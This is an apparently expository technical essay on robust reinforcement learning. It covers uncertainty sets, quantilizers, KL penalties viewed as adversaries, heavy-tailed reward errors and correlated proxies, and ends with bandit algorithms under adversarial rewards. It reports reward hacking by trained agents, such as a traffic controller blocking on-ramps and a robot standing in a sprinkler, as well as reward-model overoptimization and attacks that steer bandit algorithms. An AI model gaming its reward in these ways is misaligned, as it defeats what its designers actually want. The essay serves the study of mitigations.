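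This model, "lightning does not strike twice", is not rectangular in the original states, but it becomes solvable if each state also records the number of departures so far. A budget of k departures requires k + 1 copies of every state, so 1,000 states become 3,000 with a budget of two. At each step, the adversary either leaves the dynamics alone or moves to the next copy, whichever gives the lower value. A generalisation called k-rectangularity extends this method to any set in which past choices leave only a few distinct sets of possibilities for the future. Grand-Clément points out that the policy depends on observing when a departure has occurred. A robot's fall doesn't usually reveal whether the risk of falling was still 1 per cent or had risen to 20 per cent.

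### Setting the radius from data

Data can supply the radius when the uncertainty comes from a limited number of observations. Let P⁰ be the true dynamics, and let z be the worst-case return of the max-min policy π over a set built from the data. Then

$$\Pr\left( R(\pi, P^0) \ge z \right) \; \ge \; \Pr\left( P^0 \in \mathcal{P} \right).$$

If the procedure for drawing the set captures the truth 95 per cent of the time, the policy will achieve its worst-case return over the set, or better, at least 95 per cent of the time. The actual figure is often higher, because the policy may well achieve that return even when the set misses the truth.

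For one probability estimated from n independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent radius of √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.14 for 100 trials and 0.014 for 10,000. But a transition table has many entries, and covering 1,000 of them simultaneously, each estimated from 100 trials, requires a radius of 0.23 by the same method. The designer can use a smaller radius wherever the system has collected more data.

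The designer also has to choose how to measure distance, and this choice determines which errors the set can include. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probabilities by their ratios. If a robot never fell in 500 trials and the estimated probability of falling is therefore zero, every distribution within a finite divergence of the estimate also gives falling zero probability. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, so a radius of 0.05 allows a 5 per cent chance of falling even though no fall was observed. For a safety problem, that seems to me a strong reason to prefer total variation, or else to add the missing outcome to the estimate by hand.

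Wasserstein distance also measures how far the probability moves, and the designer decides what counts as far. In Grand-Clément's version, the designer starts with several estimated transition tables, perhaps from different simulators, and caps the average amount by which the adversary can shift them. Only the average of the shifted tables affects the return, so the problem is again s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state. The designer still has to guess the cap and the distance measure unless she has relevant data.

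None of these methods measures how much the real world differs from the environment where the designer gathered her data. A million simulated flights won't correct the simulator's errors about wind. Liu and Xu (2025) study this situation in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, where the data come from one environment and the policy is deployed in another. In their method, the designer supplies the radius ρ. With more data, the gap between the learned policy and the best policy for that ρ shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of recorded runs, but the extra data don't show whether ρ was large enough.

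### Averaging instead of taking the worst

Soft robustness replaces the minimum over the set with an average. Instead of guessing a boundary for the set, the designer guesses a probability distribution ν over the possible dynamics and maximises the expected return under it. This guarantees good average performance if ν is right, but not good performance under any particular member of the set.

Links between quantities still matter when averaging over p. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the ramp-and-crate plan succeeds 22 per cent of the time when both surfaces share p, and 25 per cent when each has its own independent draw. Treating one unknown as two, which was far too cautious under the worst case, is slightly too optimistic under the average.

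If the dynamics are redrawn at random at every step, only the average transition table matters and the problem is an ordinary one. If they are drawn once and then stay fixed, finding the best policy is intractable in general, even with two candidate models. In practice, engineers use approximations. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) mentions a robotics project that fitted a random model of the dynamics and ran a standard training algorithm on samples from it.

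"Soft-robust" also has another meaning, in which the adversary may choose any dynamics but pays a penalty for departing from the estimate. For example, a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 9. Under this criterion, it is worth 8.4 if the penalty is 10 per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, and 4.5 if the penalty is 2. The designer must now choose a penalty instead of a radius, which is no easier.

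She might find it easier to say how much she cares about bad luck. The average of the worst fifth of outcomes is 5 for this gamble, which is also the worst average under any distribution that makes no outcome more than five times as likely as the estimate does. Choosing the fraction therefore determines the uncertainty set. Over many steps, the factor of five applies to whole runs rather than single steps, so the set isn't rectangular.

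### Sets that keep the links

Recent work has made both kinds of set more practical. For s-rectangular sets with a budget in each state, Ho and colleagues reduce each update to a few simple projection problems. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the same problem without an adversary. Computing time is therefore a much weaker reason than before to let the adversary treat every action separately.

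Liu and Xu restrict the direction of the errors by assuming that the true dynamics are a mixture of known modes, such as calm and gusty flight, in unknown proportions. The adversary can change only the proportions. If the drone reaches its target with probability 0.9 in calm air and 0.5 in gusts, and the calm share is between 3/8 and 5/8, the overall probability is between 0.65 and 0.75. Dynamic programming still works, but only because the adversary may choose different proportions for each state and action. The set therefore doesn't account for the ramp and the floor being the same material. It may also exclude the true dynamics if the list of modes is wrong or incomplete.

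Kumar and colleagues keep the errors in different states and actions linked by putting a single limit β on the error of the entire transition table. The adversary can divide β among the states and actions in infinitely many ways, and each division gives an (s,a)-rectangular set, for which the worst case is easy to compute. The remaining problem is to find the most damaging division. The adversary gains most where the possible next states differ widely in value and where the policy often visits the state and takes the action, a frequency called the occupancy measure. Kumar and colleagues describe the resulting methods as the first for computing a policy's worst case over sets with a single limit of this kind.

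The usual hardness proof needs a set with many flat faces, so it doesn't apply to their set, though the problem may still be hard. They also assume that β is too small to push any probability below zero. This is a severe restriction because many transition tables already contain zeros.

Another approach adjusts the whole policy in small steps that improve its worst case, instead of solving state by state. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) proves that such a method can reach the global optimum. It also gives a faster way to approximate the worst case, with an error that grows as the set gets further from rectangular. According to the paper, the statistically best sets often aren't rectangular.

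Small steps can get stuck, however, at a policy that no small change improves. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* gives counterexamples to the general property that would rule this out, though it holds under further conditions, such as a unique worst case. Veeravalli and colleagues extend the small-step approach to systems that move in continuous time, with a neural network representing the unknown part of the dynamics. The same network parameters affect every state, so links arise naturally, and the authors acknowledge that their method may need a correction when the set is far from rectangular. (Measured results from simulated robots come later.)

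### When the truth lies outside the set

If the true dynamics are not in the set, the worst-case return computed over it is no longer a lower bound. If the designer allows a shared p between 0.2 and 0.8 but the real value is 0.1, the ramp-and-crate plan succeeds 9 per cent of the time, below the computed worst case of 16 per cent, and the fallback would have been better.

How much a small miss can cost depends on how far ahead the system plans. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and not depend on the next state, and suppose the true probabilities differ from the nearest member of the set by at most ε in total variation at every state and action. The return can then fall short of the promise by at most

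$$\frac{\gamma \, \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.9 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, so a miss of one percentage point per step could in principle eliminate nearly all of the possible value. A long task needs either a much more accurate uncertainty set or a chance to correct course along the way.

A set can also miss the true values by linking parameters that vary separately. If someone has resurfaced the ramp, p could be 0.2 and p′ 0.8. Each number is within its range, but the pair isn't in the shared set, and the plan succeeds 4 per cent of the time. The rectangular set includes this pair. Its 4 per cent guarantee would hold even if both surfaces had p = 0.1, a value outside its range, because the set already includes a worse case.

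## How much of the reward should the designer distrust?

A designer who lets the adversary choose any reward gets no worthwhile guarantee, by the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. She has to trust some part of the reward, and she can do this in several ways. She can assume the stated reward is correct except for a penalty it may omit, let the adversary alter any reward but penalize it for doing so, or assume only that the stated and true rewards are correlated.

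All of these depend on a reference policy, which is a known policy whose behaviour the designer accepts, such as the model before training. She has some evidence about how well the proxy works on the reference policy's behaviour. The further a new policy moves from that behaviour, the more damage the adversary can do.

### A hidden cost

Suppose the designer writes down a utility U(a) for every action a and believes it is correct, except that it may leave out some kinds of harm. Call the omitted harm c(a) ≥ 0. She doesn't know c, but she has a base distribution D, such as a record of what people do in the same situation, and she thinks the average omitted harm under D is at most k. This is often plausible, because people usually avoid harms such as breaking a vase even when they forget to write them down.

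Jessica Taylor's proposal for this situation is the quantilizer, which ranks actions by U and then picks at random from the top fraction q of D. With q = 1 it simply imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser of U. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes it safe. Actions above the cut-off get probability D(a)/q, actions below it get zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever is left. No action therefore gets more than D(a)/q, and

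$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. The proof assumes only that the cost function c is never negative, so the limit holds even if an adversary picks c after seeing the quantilizer.

No other strategy with the same limit on hidden cost earns more stated utility. Suppose a strategy chooses some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q. The adversary can then put the entire hidden cost on that action by setting its cost to k/D(a), which still averages k under D. The strategy's expected cost then exceeds the limit of k/q. Any strategy that guarantees the limit must therefore keep the probability of every action a at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer earns the most stated utility under these caps because it gives the actions with the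 highest utility as much probability as the caps allow before moving to the next best.

The guaranteed value is the average stated utility minus k/q. If U is spread evenly between 0 and 10 under D, this is

$$10 - 5q - \frac{k}{q},$$

which is highest at q = √(k/5). For k = 0.05 the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 9. Pure imitation guarantees only 4.95, and so does the much greedier choice of q = 0.01.

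Sequences of decisions need more care because the increases in probability multiply. Suppose a trading system makes 20 choices to buy or sell, and the base distribution gives each option a 50% chance. A system that always follows one particular sequence makes each choice only twice as likely as before, but it makes the whole sequence about a million times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence (for example, because another computer reads the trades as the bits of a program and runs it), the hidden harm can be a million times the base level. If the harm adds up over separate choices, the factor is still 2.

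For additive harm, quantilizers extend to Markov decision processes. The hidden harm becomes an unknown penalty in the reward for each step, and the cap applies to the occupancy measure, the frequency of each state and action. With the usual discounting, the best policy needs only the current state, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

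The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the designer forgot only harms. Suppose the forgotten part can also be a benefit of up to 1 per action. In the example with k = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the adversary can now give the top 10 per cent of actions a hidden harm of 9.5 and the other 90 per cent a hidden benefit of 1, and the average under D is still a net harm of 0.05. The guarantee drops from 9 to zero. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, rather than anything in between.

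A quantilizer is therefore useful when the demonstrations are good, the stated utility tends to be too high, and a result that people achieve perhaps one time in ten would be good enough. It can't do anything that nobody in the base distribution has done.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. A car had to reach a finishing line but got its proxy reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot got its reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Maximisers exploited all three flaws and earned less true reward than quantilizers trained on human play. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee covered only pinball, and it applies to an exact quantilizer, which a network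 that learns from 380 recorded games only approximates.

### An adversary who has to pay

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

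A small β means a heavy penalty. The formula contains no explicit adversary, but Ortega and Lee (2014) proved in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that it is equivalent to a game against one. The agent chooses a policy, then an imaginary opponent subtracts an amount from each action's reward and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount.

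Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the opponent's penalty with an equivalent limit, which makes it easier to see what the agent has protection against. If the opponent lowers the reward of action a by Δ(a), or raises it when Δ(a) is negative, the limit is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta \Delta(a)} \le 1.$$

The equivalence takes only a few lines to prove. Write p(a) for π₀(a)e^{βΔ(a)}. The limit means that p adds up to at most 1, and Δ(a) equals log(p(a)/π₀(a)) divided by β. The opponent's total damage is then

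$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) - \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}\right].$$

The last sum is never negative when p adds up to at most 1, and it is zero when p equals π. The most the opponent can reduce the expected reward is therefore KL/β, and subtracting that from the expected reward gives back the penalised objective.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. With β = 10, the best policy picks the better answer 95 per cent of the time. The opponent's worst alteration lowers that answer's reward by 0.064 and raises the other's by 0.236, leaving both at about 1.036. With β = 1, the best policy picks the better answer only 57 per cent of the time, and the opponent brings both rewards to 0.961. Ortega and Lee prove that the opponent always equalises the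 rewards in this way. A policy that always picked the same answer would be easier for the opponent to exploit.

The opponent can't lower every reward, because the sum would exceed 1. In a problem with many steps, this limit applies within each state. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

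The opponent also cannot lower any single reward by more than log(1/π₀(a))/β, which is about 14/β for an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million. The adversary in the hidden-cost model could assign the same answer a cost of a million times k. A KL penalty therefore protects against moderate errors everywhere, but not against an enormous error in the reward for something the reference policy rarely does.

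### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how serious this gap can be. It writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A power law such as 1/t³ falls this slowly, but the tail of a normal distribution does not.

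X corresponds to Δ in the game above, since subtracting it from the proxy gives the true reward. The penalised score is a lower bound on the true reward only if e^{βX} averages at most 1 under the reference policy. If the average is larger but finite, the designer can correct for it by subtracting a constant. But if the error is heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every positive β, so no penalty is heavy enough to bring the error within the opponent's limit.

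Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have as high an average proxy reward as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. It raises the probability of outputs that score above t to about 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy reward goes up by at least about 1, and the KL divergence depends on how rare those outputs were:

| Chance of a score above t under the reference policy | KL divergence, t = 100 | KL divergence, t = 10,000 |
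|---|---|---|
| Power law, 1/t³ | 0.08 | 0.0017 |
| Exponential | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Normal | 50 | 5,000 |

With the power law, the more extreme the outputs, the less the policy has to depart from its original behaviour to achieve the same gain. With t = 10,000, the policy does what it did before 99.99 per cent of the time, so its true reward hardly changes unless the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. With a normal distribution, achieving the gain through extreme outputs requires a much larger departure than a general shift towards slightly better scores.

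Selection can fail even when the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose the true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, X is an independent power-law error, and a designer keeps only outputs that score above 100. Nearly all of these outputs score that high because X is huge, since a true reward near 100 is far rarer. Their average true reward is then close to that of the reference policy, and Kwa and colleagues prove that the difference approaches zero as the threshold rises. Selection still found good options in the earlier example of choosing the best of a hundred because the errors there were normal.

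When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the result is much better. If the true reward has no upper limit, the amount the policy achieves grows without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty. The errors must be independent, though, and not just average zero at every level of true reward. Suppose the proxy is exact except on ordinary outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary outputs, so the true reward of the selected outputs can't rise much above 1, however strongly the designer selects for high scores.

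To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, for a KL divergence of 13.35.

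This is decent evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although a better search might find worse outputs. It doesn't explain why earlier work found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors aren't independent of quality. They claim only that the KL penalty doesn't rule out the catastrophic policies, not that training would find them.

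A designer can avoid heavy tails by bounding the reward, and a verifier that returns only 0 or 1 is already bounded. Bounding is harmless if the huge scores were errors, but it is a bad idea for a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Once a loss reaches the bound, a larger loss doesn't lower the reward any further, so the agent has no incentive to avoid it.

### Trusting only a correlation

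*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a designer who chooses a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a measure that rises and falls with what she wants. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys, because ordinary drivers move faster when traffic is flowing well. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, even if the two rewards differ greatly elsewhere.

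They also define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy. In a simulation, a controller of self-driving cars did this by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. Average speed rose because cars on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the ramps remained stuck.

The chi-squared divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy by comparing their occupancy measures. Let L(s,a) be the ratio of how often π visits state s and takes action a to how often the reference policy does. The divergence is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. For a quantilizer that keeps the top third of the reference policy's behaviour, L is 3 for that third and 0 for the rest, so the divergence is 2. For one that keeps the top fifth, it is 4.

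Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) trains on the proxy minus a multiple of the square root of the divergence. It can't calculate the divergence directly, so it trains a second network to predict which of the two policies produced a given state and action, and uses that network's confidence to estimate L.

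This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, the usual penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each state, while ORPO also considers where those actions lead. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the reference policy step by step, but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes single answers, the two comparisons are equivalent. Second, the chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does something very unlikely under the reference policy. The overrated sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it 1 per cent of the time gives a KL divergence of 13.35 and a chi-squared divergence with more than 570 digits.

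Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the diabetes environment, the proxy was the cost of treatment, and the true reward was the patient's health. A gardening robot could get extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made all its tomatoes look watered. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one. The table gives true reward, and higher is better.

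| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
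| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Training without a penalty gave very poor results in every case. The occupancy penalty made the most difference for glucose, where small changes add up over many steps, and very little for the language model. These results are for the best penalty weight in each case, chosen using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy can't do.

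### Playing against every correlated reward

ORPO trains on one proxy and regularizes the policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead let an adversary choose the true reward from all those with correlation r to the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst such choice. They solve the adversary's problem with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same answer.

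Rescale the proxy f and the true reward R so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. This doesn't affect which policy is best. Every reward with correlation r to the proxy then has the form

$$R = r f + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; Z,$$

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with f. The adversary's only choice is Z. The return of π is the average of L × R under the reference policy, and L splits up in a similar way:

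$$L = 1 + g f + W.$$

Here W is the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy score doesn't account for. It is uncorrelated with f, and its variance is χ² − g². Since Z is uncorrelated with the other two terms, the average of L × Z equals the average of W × Z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary can't push this below −√(χ² − g²), and it reaches that value by making Z proportional to −W. The designer should therefore solve

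$$\max_\pi \; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The worst true reward penalises behaviour that the new policy chooses more often for reasons other than a higher proxy score. If the policy shifts towards high-scoring behaviour strictly in proportion to the score, W is zero and the full gain of r × g is safe.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement in true reward is 0.8 − 0.6√(χ² − 1):

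| Chi-squared divergence | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

A policy that is certain to improve on the reference policy at a divergence of 2 could do worse than it if the same proxy gain took a divergence of 4. Both guarantees reach zero at the same divergence, g²/(1 − r²), so the same policies are certain to improve under either one. The newer one guarantees a larger improvement for policies that achieve their proxy gain with less divergence.

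The designer can also use the formula to judge a quantilizer. If proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.8, keeping the top third guarantees a gain of at least 0.33, and keeping the top fifth guarantees at least 0.26. Keeping the top tenth could lead to a loss of up to 0.06.

### What the max-min policies achieved

Liu and colleagues ran their method in the same five environments, with reference policies that score somewhat differently from those in the earlier table. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, and the reference policy is at zero.

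| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

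Max-min training improved the worst case in every environment, often enormously. On the true reward, it did better than ORPO in two environments and worse in three. This is roughly what one would expect, because the max-min policy has to allow for many possible rewards, and the true reward is only one of them.

Every worst case in the table is negative. The reference policy has g = 0 and χ² = 0, so its worst case is zero, and a perfect solution to the max-min problem cannot score lower. The trained policies therefore fall well short of the optimum. In the pandemic environment, training with r = 0.1 should have kept the policy close to the reference policy, but it produced a true reward of −18.5, compared with −12.0 for the reference policy. The problem seems to be the training and the estimates of L, not the objective.

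Results were better when the designer knew which features the reward depends on. Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, nonnegative weights. In traffic, these features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can then change only the weights instead of choosing an arbitrary Z. Against this weaker adversary, the policy trained with known features had a worst case of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic, while ORPO had −0.69 and −2.41. Because the worst cases for the policy trained with known features are positive, it is guaranteed to be an improvement if the list of features is right.

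The list was wrong in both environments. The true reward in traffic used journey time instead of speed, and the pandemic proxy left out political cost. When the adversary could use the correct features, the same policies' worst cases fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic. The max-min policy trained without any features had a slightly better worst case in traffic, at −0.06, but a much worse one in the pandemic, at −1.11. The worst-case weights can also show the designer where her proxy is vulnerable. In traffic, the adversary put most weight on the distance between cars.

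The designer still has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, but this comparison isn't fair because the adversary chooses from a different set of rewards at each value. They also suggest getting the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and estimating r from that. If 100 independent examples give a correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guarantee at a divergence of 2 from 0.20 to 0.02. With 1,000 examples, the lower end is 0.78 and the guarantee is 0.15.

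### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

The correlation is an average over what the reference policy does. If that policy never takes some action in some state, the adversary can make the true reward there arbitrarily low without changing r, the mean or the variance. The guarantee therefore applies only to policies that avoid all such actions. Quantilizers and KL penalties have the same restriction for the same reason.

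Keeping a policy within familiar behaviour is difficult. In traffic, about 4 in every 10,000 steps taken by ORPO policies involved states and actions that the reference policy had never visited, because the network that estimates L had too little training to detect them. Training it for longer halved the figure, and the max-min policy brought it to zero. In the pandemic and glucose environments the network found no unfamiliar behaviour, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed some.

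The worst-case figures in the table leave out unfamiliar behaviour, so they can omit most of the risk. In the tomato environment, the max-min policy spent about 1 step in 100,000 on such behaviour, and ORPO spent about 25 in 100,000. If the worst such step had a reward of −100,000, the max-min policy's worst case would go from −1.4 to −2.4, and ORPO's from −1.5 to about −26.5.

Rare behaviour is also a problem, even though the guarantee formally covers it. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that it overrates one action by 100 standard deviations, and the reference policy takes that action one time in a million. The correlation is still 0.995, and a designer who checked 1,000 examples would almost certainly see no errors.

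## Can an algorithm cope with random and adversarial rewards without being told which it faces?

Every method discussed so far requires the designer to describe the possible errors before training, by choosing a set, setting a penalty or guessing a correlation. A learner that makes the same choice many times can sometimes do without this description, because each reward also gives it information about how the rewards arise. Most of the theory concerns the multi-armed bandit described earlier, here with K arms.

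### Two algorithms for two kinds of reward

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, is the standard algorithm for stochastic rewards. In round t it gives each arm an index, made up of the arm's average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest index:

$$\text{index}_i = \text{average}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}.$$

Here n is the number of times UCB has played the arm. A rarely played arm keeps a large bonus, so UCB returns to it now and then. If an arm is worse than the best one by Δ, UCB mostly stops playing it once its bonus is smaller than Δ, which takes a number of plays proportional to (ln T)/Δ². Each of those plays adds Δ to the regret, for a total of order (ln T)/Δ.

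Exp3 is the standard algorithm for adversarial rewards. It picks its arm at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as an arm's estimated total loss L̂ grows:

$$p_i \propto e^{-\eta \hat L_i}.$$

The learning rate η sets how quickly Exp3 reacts. Since the learner sees only one arm's loss per round, Exp3 divides that loss by the probability of having picked the arm, and records zero for the others. An arm with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.1 therefore adds 5 to its estimate one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 0.5. The estimates are correct on average for any sequence of losses the adversary chooses, and the regret is at most of order √(KT), apart from a small factor that depends on K.

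With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the stochastic rate, (ln T)/Δ, is about 138 and the adversarial rate, √(KT), is about 1,414. These figures leave out constants, so they show only orders of magnitude. A learner that always played the worse arm would lose 100,000. The stochastic rate's advantage almost disappears if the gap is 0.01, because (ln T)/Δ is then about 1,382.

### Fooling UCB

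UCB makes no random choices, so anyone who knows the algorithm and controls the rewards can work out its next pick. Suppose there are two arms, and in each of a million rounds an adversary sets the reward to 0 for the arm UCB will pick and 1 for the other. UCB then gets no reward. The two arms' rewards add up to a million, so the better arm's total is at least 500,000, and UCB's regret is at least that. The adversary can write out the whole sequence beforehand by simulating UCB, so it doesn't need to observe the picks.

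UCB can also fail on much less contrived data. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, tested several algorithms on rewards that alternate between good and bad phases, each 1.6 times as long as the one before. With a gap of 0.1 between the two arms, their average rewards are 1 and 0.9 in a good phase and 0.1 and 0 in a bad one, so the same arm is always better on average and only the general level changes. UCB's regret grew almost linearly, and so did that of Thompson sampling, a popular alternative that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far.

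An arm's average now depends partly on when the algorithm played it. If UCB is playing the worse arm when a good phase begins, that arm's average rises with every play, while the better arm's average still includes the bad phase. UCB may then keep playing the worse arm until the phase ends, and the latest phase makes up about three-eighths of all rounds so far.

An attacker can get UCB to favour a particular arm with little tampering. Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the attacker's preferred arm has an average of 0.5. Whenever UCB plays the best arm, the attacker lowers its reward by 0.2 on average, so it appears to be worse than the other arm by 0.1. UCB then plays the best arm only about 1,382 times in a million rounds. The attacker alters the rewards by a total of about 276, and UCB loses nearly 100,000 in reward. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks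 on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that tampering which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds can steer standard stochastic algorithms in this way. Because UCB is efficient, it soon plays the arm that looks worse only rarely, so the attacker seldom has to alter a reward.

### What Exp3 loses on easy data

Exp3 resists such sequences by learning slowly. For two arms and a million rounds, the standard worst-case analysis gives a learning rate η of about 0.0008. If the rewards are random and the arms' means differ by 0.1, their estimated total losses differ by about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and Exp3 still plays the worse arm 30 per cent of the time. If we ignore the noise in the estimates, its total regret is (ln 2)/η, or about 830. A higher learning rate would reduce this regret but weaken the guarantee against an adversary.

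Bubeck and Slivkins note in *The best of both worlds* (2012) that the original Exp3, which picks an arm uniformly at random in a small share of rounds, has regret of order √T or more even when rewards are random. How much this matters in practice depends on tuning. In Zimmert and Seldin's tests on random rewards, Exp3 did roughly as well as UCB.

### Testing for randomness

Bubeck and Slivkins designed a single algorithm, SAO, that achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that the rewards are random until it finds evidence that they are not. With two arms, it plays both equally often until one looks clearly better. It then mostly plays that arm but keeps sampling the other with a probability that falls over time, reaching 5 per cent when the run is ten times as long as the initial exploration.

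After every round, SAO checks whether the data still look random. One check is that the estimated gap stays close to its size at the end of the exploration. Another compares two estimates of each arm's average reward. The first is a plain average over the rounds in which SAO played the arm, which gives extra weight to periods when it played the arm often. The second divides each reward by the probability of playing the arm in that round, which weights all periods equally. If an arm's rewards drift, the two estimates diverge. As soon as any check fails, SAO switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

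SAO's regret on random rewards grows like (ln T)² instead of ln T. For a million rounds, that is 191 instead of 14. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, proved that the square is unavoidable for an algorithm that must also keep its adversarial regret near √T with high probability. In their proof, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other averages 0.375. They divide the run into phases, each three times as long as the last. An algorithm with regret of order ln T can't try the worse arm often, so in some phase it tries that arm only a few times. From that phase on, the adversary raises the arm's average to 0.625. If each reward from it is either 0 or 1 and the algorithm tries it ten times, it will see four or fewer 1s about 13 per cent of the time, and could easily miss the change. Missing it for a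 whole phase makes the regret almost linear.

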